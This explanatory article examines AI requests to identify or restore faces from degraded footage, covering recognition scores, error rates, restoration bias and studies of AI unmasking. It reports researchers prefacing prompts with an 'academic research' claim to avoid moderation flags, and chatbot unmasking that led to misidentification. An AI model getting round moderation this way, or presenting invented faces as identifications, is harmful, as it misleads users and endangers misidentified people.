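# How AI assistants should handle requests to identify people from degraded footage

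## Requests about unclear faces and how identification works

People now often give an AI assistant, a chatbot that accepts images, a poor picture of someone's face and ask for a clearer face or a name. Typically, a user uploads a night-time still from a doorbell camera and asks "who is this?" The still shows a hooded person on the porch whose face is a few dozen pixels wide. A parcel may be missing, or the user may wonder which neighbour called. The still is a degraded image, meaning one in which a face is blurred, small, dark, noisy, compressed, turned away or partly covered.

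In *Familiar Faces*, the doorbell maker Ring describes a feature that names only people the owner has saved, up to 50. For anyone else, the owner gets an alert such as "New Face at Front Door" or just a notice that a person is there. Even with a list this short, Ring puts the recognition range at about 6 feet for its 1080p cameras and 9 to 13 feet for sharper ones, and warns that masks, sunglasses, low light and quick movement cause mistakes. An assistant that receives the still in a chat usually has less to work with, because it has one frame and no list of the household's visitors.

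### What the user may want

"Who is this?" can be a request for several tasks. The simplest is to describe what is visible, such as a dark hooded jacket, a rucksack, perhaps a beard. The assistant needs only the picture and some care about which details are really in it. A guess at age or sex also counts as description. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) distinguishes such guesses from face recognition because they analyse one image, while recognition compares two.

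A user who asks for a clearer picture may just want conventional processing, such as brightening, cropping or averaging video frames, which uses only what the camera recorded. The 2015 *Image Processing Guidelines* from SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, accept such changes in forensic work if the examiner keeps the original and documents each step. Each change has a drawback. For example, too much brightening wipes out detail in the light areas, and heavy sharpening also sharpens the noise. SWGDE counts frame averaging among the usual ways to clarify video. Random noise differs from frame to frame, so combining several frames of the same scene partly cancels it. For conventional processing, the assistant needs the recorded pixels and some idea of what degraded them.

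Generative restoration uses an AI model to produce a sharp face from a degraded one by filling in likely detail. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers, Resch distinguishes older methods, which calculate new pixels from the original ones by fixed formulas, from generative tools, which draw on patterns from other images. An assistant could return the person's true face only if it already knew what that person looked like. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), guidance hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the additions "artificial pixel information" and warns that a better-looking face may be no more usable for identification. "Enhance this" can refer to either simple adjustment or generative restoration, and an assistant whose only image tool is a generative model may redraw a face when the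 user wanted it brighter.

Unmasking means using an AI model to invent the part of a face hidden by a mask or other covering. Gizmodo's *World's Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026) describes users of the social network X asking its chatbot, Grok, to do this in a kidnapping case. An accurate result would require an unmasked picture of the same person, which would require already knowing who they were.

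Some users have no photograph and want a face drawn from a description. The result is a composite, a likeness built from a witness's memory by an artist or with software. Police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used ChatGPT to turn a witness-based sketch into a lifelike image, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). The assistant would need the witness's memory of the face, but a few sentences convey little of it. The resulting picture looks like a photograph but is no better as evidence than the sketch it was based on.

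Other users supply two pictures and ask whether they show the same person. Answering reliably requires a sound measure of how similar two faces are and a known error rate for pictures of that quality. It doesn't require naming anyone, but a "yes" identifies the person in one picture if the user knows who is in the other.

Naming means stating who a pictured person is based on their face. It requires everything a comparison requires, plus a set of faces with names attached, either in a database or in what a model has retained about well-known people from its training. Reading a name off a badge or caption is not naming in this sense.

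### From a face to a yes or no

Specialised face recognition software compares and names faces in three steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) lists as detection, feature extraction and comparison. A detector finds the face, and the software crops and resizes it. The result is typically a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide, according to the National Academies. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs of each person, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates even when the light, angle or expression differs.

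The last step compares two lists and gives a similarity score, a number for how alike the two faces are. Cooper and Farid (2026), who studied unmasking, used a common recognition system called ArcFace, which describes each face with 512 numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows *a* and *b*:

score = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

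The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. In Cooper and Farid's tests, two clear photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, an angle of about 45 degrees. Photographs of two different people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04, close to a right angle. The standard deviation was 0.08 in both groups, so with good photographs the two groups' scores hardly overlap.

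Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The software reports a match if the score is at or above the threshold, and no match if it is below. The false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that the software wrongly reports as a match at a given threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of image pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects at that threshold.

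Suppose a tester has ten pairs of photographs (the numbers here are invented). Five pairs show the same person twice and score 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.51 and 0.38. The other five show two different people and score 0.44, 0.27, 0.19, 0.11 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Different people accepted | False match rate | Same person rejected | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
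| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold eliminates both false matches and false non-matches, so whoever sets it decides which error to tolerate. Real tests use far more pairs, and the definitions in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) call for different-person pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Otherwise, easy comparisons between people who look very different would make a system seem more accurate. Cooper and Farid give a false non-match rate of 0.0049% for ordinary photographs at a threshold meant to allow one false match in a million. They had only 100 same-person pairs, so a figure that small must come from a curve fitted to the scores rather than a count of errors. It is still a fair sign of how well the method works on good pictures.

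People easily misread these scores. A score of 0.71 does not mean a 71 percent chance that the two faces belong to one person. Each developer uses its own scale, and the National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 19,000. A low score can come from two different people or from one bad photograph, so a low score for the doorbell image doesn't rule anyone out. Very poor photographs can also produce falsely high scores.

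### One pair or a whole database

Unlocking a phone with face recognition takes a one-to-one comparison, in which the software checks a face against the owner's stored template. Identifying a stranger takes a one-to-many search, which compares the face with every entry in a database, and each entry is another chance of a false match.

False matches become more likely as the number of saved faces grows. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and comparisons are independent. If a doorbell owner has saved 50 faces, the chance that a stranger matches at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. In a database of a million faces, about 100 wrong people would match at the same threshold. Operators of large databases therefore set stricter thresholds and miss more true matches.

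A single rate also hides differences between groups. For one algorithm, NIST found that searches on East Asian women who were not in the database produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches on Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, but the added chances of error account for only a small part of the gap.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that a search has two settings, one for how many faces to return and one for how similar a face must be to qualify. Police investigators usually don't set a similarity requirement, so their software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in the database, whether or not the person they want is there. A human reviewer then has to reject the wrong candidates.

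The reliability of the top result on that list depends on the picture. The National Academies report that, with clear photographs of cooperative subjects, the best algorithms return the right entry from 12 million mugshots in 99.9% of searches. They also describe a search with one heavily blurred photograph, in which two algorithms ranked the right person 16th and 42nd, so the first name on both lists was wrong. The other algorithms failed to find the person. Some searches with blurred images do succeed. Every algorithm in the test found a Boston Marathon bomber from one blurred image in which his chin was covered, and ten ranked him first. None found him from another image that was blurred, shadowed and taken from above.

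### Lineups

Witnesses also match faces, but from memory. Police test them with a lineup, a set of faces that includes one suspect and several people known to be innocent, called fillers. The witness may choose the suspect, a filler or nobody. Lineups are relevant to AI-made faces because a witness may see such a face online before the police show any photographs, and psychologists use lineups to measure how an earlier picture affects a witness's choice.

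A target-present lineup contains the person the witness saw, and a target-absent lineup does not, so its suspect is innocent. In a real case the police cannot be sure which kind they have assembled, but an experimenter who staged the crime knows and can count every error. In *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, a review of such experiments, Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020) call it a mix-up when a witness chooses an innocent person who resembles a misleading composite.

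An experimenter needs both target-present and target-absent lineups because a witness's choice depends on willingness to choose as well as on memory. Sporer and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which half of the witnesses who had seen a composite chose nobody from a target-present lineup, against 10% of those who had not. The composite may have damaged their memory. It may also have made them more cautious, which would have protected an innocent suspect. Nobody can tell whether the composite would have had that effect, because the experiment had no target-absent lineup. This gap is common in the research reviewed, which includes target-present results from nine experiments and target-absent results from three.

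Target-absent lineups, like the different-person pairs in a software test, make it possible to detect false identifications. They also help researchers test safeguards. The US National Institute of Justice's *Police Lineups* summarises research in which telling witnesses that the suspect "might or might not be present" reduced mistaken identifications in lineups without the suspect.

### Exposure and false accusation

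Correctly identifying someone can expose them. The person on the porch may be a former partner who has moved away to be safe, or a visitor who has done nothing wrong and would rather stay unknown. The National Academies say private individuals might use face recognition to identify people in sensitive situations, follow their movements or endanger them. *Amazon’s Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* (Jungco, 2025) reports a milder objection from critics, that doorbell face recognition may scan visitors who never agreed to it.

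A wrong identification can lead people to accuse an innocent person who may never have been near the camera. The National Academies write that recent false arrests involving face recognition typically began with a false match. Misidentifications can also happen without police involvement. Cooper and Farid record that after internet users "unmasked" a federal agent with Grok, the image led to a newspaper publisher being misidentified as the agent.

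Better technology lowers the risk of accusing the wrong person, but it also makes it easier to expose the person in the footage. If an assistant declines to name the hooded visitor only because the still is too blurred, a sharper camera would remove that reason. If it cites only the visitor's privacy, the user may have the face restored elsewhere and mistake the result for the visitor's real face.

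## Why software cannot recover a face the camera did not record

A camera turns the light from a face into a file, and restoration software tries to work backwards from the file to the face. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. Write *x* for the face as a perfect camera would have recorded it and *y* for the degraded image the user has. A simple model of what happened in between is

*y* = *Ax* + *n*

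where *A* stands for whatever blurred and shrank the face, and *n* is random noise. If only one *x* could have produced each *y*, software could undo the damage exactly. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that this is typically not so when the task is to remove noise or blur, or to enlarge a picture. Many different faces fit the same *y*, and no method can then find *x* without error.

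### One picture, many faces

Suppose the face in the doorbell still is 16 by 16 pixels, and the user wants it at 128 by 128. Counting only brightness, the small picture holds 256 measured values and the large one needs 16,384. Each pixel in the small picture covers an 8-by-8 block of pixels in the large one. In the simplest case, it records only the average brightness of that block, which gives one equation for 64 unknowns.

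Suppose a pixel at the corner of the eye in the small image has the value 120, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and that this value is the average of a block of 64 pixels in the large image. All 64 could be 120, which would look like smooth skin. Alternatively, half could be 80 and half 160, which could form the edge of an eyelid or a set of wrinkles. There are 256<sup>64</sup> ways to fill the block but only 256 possible averages after rounding, so each one fits 256<sup>63</sup> blocks on average, or about 5 × 10<sup>151</sup>. Nearly all of those look like static, so knowing what faces look like rules out most of them, but a great many remain.

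*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) showed that faces of different people can shrink to the same small picture. The system, built at Duke University, uses a neural network that generates photographs of people who don't exist. It searches the network's output for a face that shrinks to the user's picture. Starting from different random points, it found faces that looked like different people but all shrank to the same input. If a restored face matches the original picture when shrunk, that is therefore only weak evidence that the face is correct, because many wrong faces would match too.

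### How training faces fill the gap

A model has to choose among the faces that fit, and Bayes' rule describes the choice:

*p*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / *p*(*y*)

The left side, *p*(*x* | *y*), is the probability of a face *x* given the picture *y*. On the right, *p*(*y* | *x*) measures how well that face explains the picture, and *p*(*x*), the prior, is how probable the face was before anyone looked at the picture. Dividing by *p*(*y*) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A restoration model gets its prior from its training photographs, so if two faces explain the picture equally well, their relative probability depends only on those photographs.

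A mole can be too small to leave any trace in a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. If 2% of the training faces have a mole in a particular spot (an invented figure), the probability of a mole there is still 2% after the model has processed the picture, whoever the person is. A model that returns the most probable face will therefore show clear skin in that spot for everyone, including the people who have the mole, even though a neighbour might have recognised a person by it.

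Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, work through a case with animals. Dogs make up 80% of the pictures and cats 20%. The pictures are so poor that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability of a dog, given that picture, is

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A method that always picks the more probable animal will return a dog every time. When Jalal and colleagues ran PULSE with a generator trained on this mix, it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats.

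In June 2020 a Twitter user put a pixelated image of Barack Obama through Face Depixelizer, an online tool that ran PULSE, and posted the result. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* describes the pixelated Obama as still recognisable and the sharp face that came out as a white man's. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Duke University's announcement of PULSE, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), had already included the researchers' warning that the system could not be used to identify people.

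Menon and colleagues tried widening the search and using many more starting points. Neither made a difference, which left the generator as the most likely cause. They cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the generator's faces were white and 10.1% Black. Jalal and colleagues think the method is also partly responsible, because picking the most probable face makes a majority in the training data even larger in the output. They propose posterior sampling, which draws a face at random according to its probability. Given the most catlike picture in the animal example, posterior sampling would return a cat one time in three instead of never. Errors in the two directions would balance, though any single result could still be wrong.

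Training on more varied faces helps, but only partly. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained five upsampling methods on a racially balanced set of faces and on a skewed one. Most of the methods were less fair when trained on the skewed set, but none passed the statistical tests for fairness and diversity even with balanced training.

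Newer general-purpose image editors can also lighten skin without being asked to. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three of them 84 clear portraits with instructions that didn't mention skin or race, such as showing the person as a doctor. AI raters found lighter skin in 72–75% of the results for Indian and Black portraits, against 44% for white ones. Human raters saw less lightening overall but confirmed a difference between racial groups. The study tested editing rather than restoration, so the percentages don't carry over to blurred faces. However, a dark image from a doorbell camera gives an editor less information about skin tone than these portraits did.

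### Why the sharper face is less accurate

The output with the smallest average error is the average of all the faces that fit the footage, weighted by probability. Eyelashes and wrinkles fall in slightly different places in each face, so averaging smears them. This is why older enlargement software, which developers trained to minimise error, produced blurry faces.

A single pixel shows how a sharper picture can be less accurate. Suppose the pixel is black (0) in half of the faces that fit the picture and light grey (100) in the other half, and nothing in the picture favours either value. The table gives three ways to fill in the pixel.

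| Value returned | Looks like a real photograph? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | No, no fitting face has this value | 2,500 |
| 25 or 75 at random | Somewhat | 3,125 |
| 0 or 100 at random | Yes | 5,000 |

Returning 50 is always off by 50, so the average squared error is 2,500. Returning 0 or 100 is right half of the time and off by 100 the other half, so the average squared error is 5,000, twice as much.

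Blau and Michaeli proved that a conflict of this kind arises for any measure of error, whenever the picture does not determine the face. Near the limit of what is possible, a method can get closer to the truth or look more like a real photograph, but only one at the expense of the other. They call this the perception-distortion trade-off. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives an exact formula for squared error:

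*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (max{*P*\* − *P*, 0})<sup>2</sup>

Here *P* is how far the restored pictures as a group are allowed to differ from real photographs, and *D*(*P*) is the smallest possible error for that value of *P*. *D*\* is the error of the blurred average, and *P*\* is how far such averages differ from real photographs. In the example, *D*\* is 2,500 and *P*\* is 50, so the smallest possible error with full realism (*P* = 0) is 2,500 + 50<sup>2</sup> = 5,000, as in the table.

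*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for uncertainty, measured by how widely the errors spread. Perfectly realistic restorations have at least twice the uncertainty that the degraded image makes unavoidable. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) adds the error rate of a classifier that sorts the restored pictures into categories. No method can minimise that error rate, the distortion and the unnaturalness all at once. Identifying the person in a picture is this kind of classification, so the most lifelike restoration may not be the best one for telling people apart.

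A realistic appearance is also poor evidence that an enlarged face is accurate. In a test by Menon and colleagues, 40 people rated images of faces from 1 to 5. Faces that PULSE had enlarged from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128 averaged 3.60, and the original photographs averaged 3.74.

Restoration methods have improved since then, but they still have to rely on guesswork. *HDRFace* (2026) presents a restorer that preserves identity better than earlier ones and shows where it fails. When the image is very badly degraded, the pose and layout of the face survive, but the eyes may change shape slightly and the beard, teeth or earrings may be wrong. The system works from an intermediate restoration, and a confident mistake there can carry through to the final face.

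### What processing can still do

Information theory has a general result on this, the data processing inequality. In restoration, the person affects the degraded image, and the restored image depends on the person only through the degraded one:

person → degraded image → restored image

Under that condition,

*I*(person; degraded image) ≥ *I*(person; restored image)

where *I*, the mutual information, is how much seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about who is in it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state the consequence for an ideal classifier, one that makes the best possible use of whatever it receives. Processing the picture first can never make it more accurate.

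Processing can still be useful. If the hooded visitor's face has brightness values between 4 and 12, it looks black on most screens. Multiplying every value by 20 may reveal the line of the jaw, which was in the file all along. Brightening adds no information about the visitor, but it makes the recorded differences large enough for a person to see.

Software can benefit in the same way. Turgeman and Tirer prove, for a simple problem with two classes, that some form of processing improves a classifier trained on any finite number of examples. *Learning degraded image classification with restoration data fidelity* (2021) reports experiments in which restoration helped a classifier trained only on clean images but hurt one trained on degraded images. Restoration helped the first classifier by making degraded images resemble its training images, which was unnecessary for the second.

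It is less clear that generative restoration helps people recognise faces. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 by 20 or 32 by 32 pixels. They then enlarged them eightfold, either with AI or by plain interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the pixels. The AI versions looked much better, but the 126 volunteers' average recognition rate was about one percentage point lower for them. Results varied widely between celebrities. AI raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points and lowered that of Hillary Clinton by 25, though these individual figures are rough because one of the two versions of the survey had only 30 respondents. Velan and colleagues suspect that the software makes faces more ordinary, removing what sets them apart. Tommy Lee Jones came out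 looking natural but with differently shaped eyes and mouth. Three of the four authors also worked for Amped Software, which sells conventional forensic tools.

### How much information a name takes

It would be wrong to conclude that a poor picture cannot identify anyone. EFF, a US digital-rights group, explains identification in terms of bits. Each bit halves the number of people who could be the right one, so singling out one person among 8 billion takes

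log<sub>2</sub>(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits

A fact that is true of a share *p* of all people provides −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of information about who someone is. A birthday provides about 8.5 bits, since roughly one person in 365 has it. The bits from overlapping facts can't simply be added, since someone who knows a person's birthday learns nothing more from their star sign.

A 16 by 16 picture with 256 brightness levels takes up 2,048 bits, about 60 times as many as are needed to single out one person among everyone alive. Most of those bits record the light, the hood, the angle of the head and the noise, and neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. The file's size therefore doesn't show how much it reveals about identity, and a picture with few pixels may still identify someone.

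Identifying someone takes much less information when there are few candidates. Picking one of eight regular visitors takes 3 bits, and picking one of the 50 people a Ring owner can save takes 5.6 bits. A beard and a familiar way of standing might be enough. This works only if the visitor is one of the candidates. Otherwise, as with a police candidate list, the closest match is the wrong person.

The celebrity experiment suggests that people can recognise familiar faces even in tiny images. More than half of the viewers correctly named 26 of the 30 people, with results for the AI and interpolated versions combined. The task was easier because the originals were sharp frontal photographs of some of the best-known people in the world. A neighbour in a hood under a porch light is harder to recognise, but someone who knows the neighbour well may still manage it. For that viewer, the untouched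 still may be more useful than a restored face, because restoration can remove the likeness, as it did when PULSE sharpened a recognisable pixelated image of Obama.

### Where real detail can come from

More detail about the person has to come from other images of them, and the simplest source is the rest of the video. If the visitor stands still, averaging *N* frames divides the random noise by √*N*. With 25 frames, a typical error of 20 brightness levels falls to 4. Halving that takes 100 frames. A camera that records 15 frames a second captures 25 in under two seconds, so even a short clip is much more useful than one screenshot. Averaging doesn't remove blur that is the same in every frame, and if the head moves, the software has to line up the frames first.

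Small movements can even help. When the face shifts by a fraction of a pixel, each pixel averages a slightly different patch, which gives the software new equations. If a pixel covers dots 1 to 8 of a row in one frame and dots 2 to 9 in the next, subtracting the first reading from the second and multiplying by 8 gives the difference between dot 9 and dot 1, which neither frame shows alone.

The multiplication also magnifies errors. If dot 9 is 40 levels brighter than dot 1, the reading changes by only 5. Rounding both readings to whole numbers can throw that change off by 1, which becomes an error of 8 levels. Noise and a slightly wrong estimate of the shift add to the error. *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) proves that the recorded values constrain the answer less and less as the enlargement grows. *Super-Resolution* (Baker and Kanade, 2001) adds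 that if the software assumes only that images are smooth, large enlargements come out too smooth however many frames it combines. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Limits of super-resolution*, puts the practical limit at about fourfold. To go further, Baker and Kanade developed a method that draws on training samples, which they called a "hallucination algorithm".

*Super-Resolution with Structured Motion* (Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues, 2025) shows that larger gains in resolution are possible if the motion is known very precisely and the image fits certain mathematical assumptions. The motion of a visitor turning and shifting on a porch isn't known that precisely.

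Other photographs of the same person can also supply detail. This approach is well established, and recent examples include *RefSTAR* (2025) and *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025). *MyStyle* (Nitzan, Aberman and colleagues, 2022) adjusts a face generator with about 100 photographs of one person, until a region of the generator's output contains only that person's face. The software then searches this region for the face that best fits the degraded image. For a blurred picture of Michelle Obama, an ordinary generator produced a woman who merely resembled her, while the adjusted one kept her characteristic features. Someone could reasonably use this method to repair a blurred photograph of a grandmother, because they already know who is in the picture.

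When the user wants to know who the person is, the method assumes the answer. In Bayes' rule, it replaces the prior for faces in general with a prior for one person's face, which gives every other face a probability of almost zero. If a user supplies photographs of a neighbour along with the doorbell still, the restored visitor will look like the neighbour, whoever was on the porch. Jerian, who founded Amped Software and co-wrote the celebrity study, warns in *Unscrambling Pixels* that software trained on a suspect's photographs will probably return the suspect's face even if the camera filmed someone else.

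The neighbour's photographs can help as long as nobody alters the still. A tester could shrink and blur photographs of several people to match the still, then compare each one with it, allowing for the possibility that none of them fits.

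## How often restored and unmasked faces match the right person

Several research teams have measured how well a face still matches the right person after AI has sharpened or unmasked it. They usually start with a picture of someone whose identity they know, run it through an AI tool, and use face recognition software to compare the result with a real photograph of that person.

### Scores for unmasked faces

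In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested how well commercial AI tools rebuild hidden faces. They did so after internet users unmasked a federal agent in Minneapolis and spread a wrong name. They started with photographs of 400 people, half of them women, with equal numbers of Black, white, East Asian and South Asian faces, and removed the lower half of each face. ChatGPT and Gemini completed all 400 faces, but Grok completed only 80 because the researchers had to enter its pictures by hand on a website.

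The researchers also collected news photographs of 91 US senators in COVID masks, used ChatGPT and Gemini to remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. They began every request by stating that it was for academic research, because the tools' moderation occasionally flagged the task.

The table gives the average ArcFace scores.

| Pair compared | Average score |
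|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Half-face completed by Gemini, and the original | 0.52 |
| Half-face completed by Grok, and the original | 0.51 |
| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, and the portrait | 0.41 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, and the portrait | 0.38 |
| Half-face completed by ChatGPT, and the original | 0.34 |
| Two celebrities known as lookalikes | 0.15 |
| Two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

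The rebuilt faces are much closer to the right person's face than a stranger's or even a lookalike's would be, but clearly less close than a second photograph of that person. Women's faces scored lower than men's with both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Whether such scores count as matches depends on the threshold. The strangers' scores show roughly where it would have to lie to allow one false match in a million. Their standard deviation is 0.08, and on a bell curve one value in a million lies at least 4.75 standard deviations above the average:

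0.04 + 4.75 × 0.08 = 0.42

ChatGPT's senators average 0.41, so about half of them would fall short.

This threshold is a rough estimate because Cooper and Farid had only 9,800 pairs of strangers. At a rate of one in a million, those pairs would produce 0.01 false matches on average. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, cite a common rule that a test should have enough pairs to produce ten false matches on average at any rate reported from it. By that rule, 9,800 pairs cannot support a rate below about one in 1,000. Testing a rate of one in a million would take at least 4,473 people, and this test had 400.

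The tools also produce a different face each time. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. At a threshold of 0.42, about half of ChatGPT's attempts would match the senator and none of Gemini's would. A user who keeps asking until a face looks right doesn't know which guess is closest. The two tools' scores shared only 18% of their variation, so they tended to do well on different senators.

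### What the visible half contributes

The top of each completed face came from the same photograph that the researchers then compared it with, so the eyes, brows, lighting and pose already matched. ArcFace would probably have found some likeness even if the lower half had belonged to someone else, so a score of 0.52 does not by itself show that Gemini guesses hidden mouths and chins fairly well.

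Cooper and Farid give no score for the half-face before completion, or for the masked senator before unmasking. If the uncompleted half-faces averaged 0.40, Gemini's additions raised the score by 0.12 and might help a search. If they averaged 0.60, the additions lowered the score, and a searcher would do better with the masked photograph. Both averages are invented, and the published results are consistent with either. Across the 100 attempts, ChatGPT's score varied by as much as 0.25 on the same input, so the generated part does affect the score, but these results can't establish whether it helps on average.

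The study also doesn't compare the rebuilt faces with strangers' faces, so it doesn't show how often they would match the wrong person. It does suggest that they would often fail to match the right person at a strict threshold. The low scores and the variation between attempts are enough to support the paper's title, but a count of false matches would be more relevant to cases like Minneapolis.

The senators' results are also hard to interpret. On average, Gemini did worse on the senators than on the half-faces, but ChatGPT did better, scoring 0.41 against 0.34. Cooper and Farid nevertheless write that both tools did worse on the senators, and attribute this to differences in pose, lighting and facial hair between the masked photographs and the portraits. ChatGPT may have done better because a fitted mask reveals something of the jaw and nose beneath it, a possibility the researchers considered.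 Or its image model may have seen pictures of these senators in training, which would give it an advantage with famous people that it wouldn't have with a masked visitor on a porch.

### Restoring blurred and turned faces

Norman and Farid had already studied other kinds of enhancement in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (2024), which tested whether AI can restore degraded images without losing the person's identity. They tried 12 enhancement methods with two recognition systems, ArcFace and FaceNet, according to Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab and field environments*. In a later paper, they report that better-looking pictures did not reliably improve recognition and that enhancement could add flaws that harmed it.

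Biometric Update credits this study with conclusions that come from *The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (2024). In that paper, researchers blurred 100 faces and ran them through four commercial restoration programs. Three recognition systems then compared the blurred and restored faces with the original photographs. The restored faces scored no better than the blurred ones, and often worse. However, the design favoured the blurred faces, because each was a direct copy of the photograph it had to match.

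Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, set a harder task, using 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people. For each source photograph, the recognition software had to pick out a different picture of the same person from a set of six. The other five were the most similar pictures of other people.

They then altered the six photographs with AI and repeated the test. NextFace builds a 3D model of the head. CFR-GAN redraws a turned or partly covered face as if seen from the front, and CodeFormer sharpens the result.

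| Treatment of the six photographs | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

Every treatment lowered accuracy. When FaceNet matched the faces, using CFR-GAN and CodeFormer together corrected 42.1% of the wrong answers but made 21.5% of the right ones wrong. Out of every 100 answers, about 27 were wrong before treatment and 73 were right, so the treatment corrected about 11 answers and made about 16 wrong.

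Restoring only the faces the software had misidentified would avoid the losses and raise FaceNet's accuracy to 84.4%. In a real search nobody knows which answers are wrong, so Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict from the pictures when ArcFace would fail. They report that this selective method was 92.8% accurate, 3.3 percentage points higher than with untreated photographs.

That gain looks too large. Restoring every case that ArcFace got wrong corrected 31.9% of them, and this alone would produce the reported figure:

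89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5 ≈ 92.8

The classifier found only about half of the failures. Restoration fixed 221 of the 3,178 failures that the classifier flagged, but it also spoiled 31 of the 292 right answers that the classifier flagged by mistake. Selective restoration therefore produced a net gain of 190 right answers. The counts seem to come from the study's final test set of 48,965 photographs, which would make the improvement about 0.4 percentage points.

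The test also differs from real use. Norman and Farid altered the six comparison photographs instead of the source picture, which is the one a user would restore. The pictures were mostly celebrity photographs rather than surveillance images. The right person was always among the six, as in a target-present lineup, so the test couldn't show what happens when that person is missing.

### A much better result

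Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* that restoration raised recognition from 29.1% to 84.5%. The team, which includes forensic staff from Dubai Police, used the image generator Flux.1 Kontext with an add-on for faces. They describe using two photographs of each of 3,000 people from Labelled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection. They damaged one photograph of each person in seven ways, restored each version, and used the face recognition model ArcFace to compare it with the other photograph. This is a fairer test than comparing a restored face with its own original.

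Recognition rose from 4.8% to 90.5% for faces with Gaussian blur, which softens the whole picture evenly, and from 4.8% to 52.4% for pictures saved repeatedly as low-quality JPEGs. If gains this large held up on real footage, "restoration doesn't help" would be a poor basis for an assistant's rule.

The damage was artificial, though, and mostly applied one kind at a time. A still from a doorbell camera may be dark, small, blurred and compressed all at once, and Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of such combinations are harder to predict. They also don't describe any comparisons between different people. A restorer that made everyone look more alike could improve recognition in such a test while producing more false matches.

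The percentages in the breakdown by type of damage probably come from only 21 faces. Every one is a whole number of twenty-firsts (4.8% is 1/21, 52.4% is 11/21 and 90.5% is 19/21), which would be very unlikely with 3,000 people. With 21 faces, the study's 71.4% result for shrunken pictures is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 86%. Ugail and colleagues give a margin of only 1.3 percentage points for the overall gain.

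Some of the people in a test may also have been in the software's training data. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that 46.93% of the people in LFW appear in a common training set for face recognition. Training lowers the similarity scores between different people's faces, so pairs of different people from the training data score unusually low. A tester who uses those scores to choose a match threshold will set it too low and underestimate how often the software misses true matches. When Dai and colleagues removed such people from another public test, the rate of missed matches (the false non-match rate) became 3.6 times as high at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9 times as high at one in a million.

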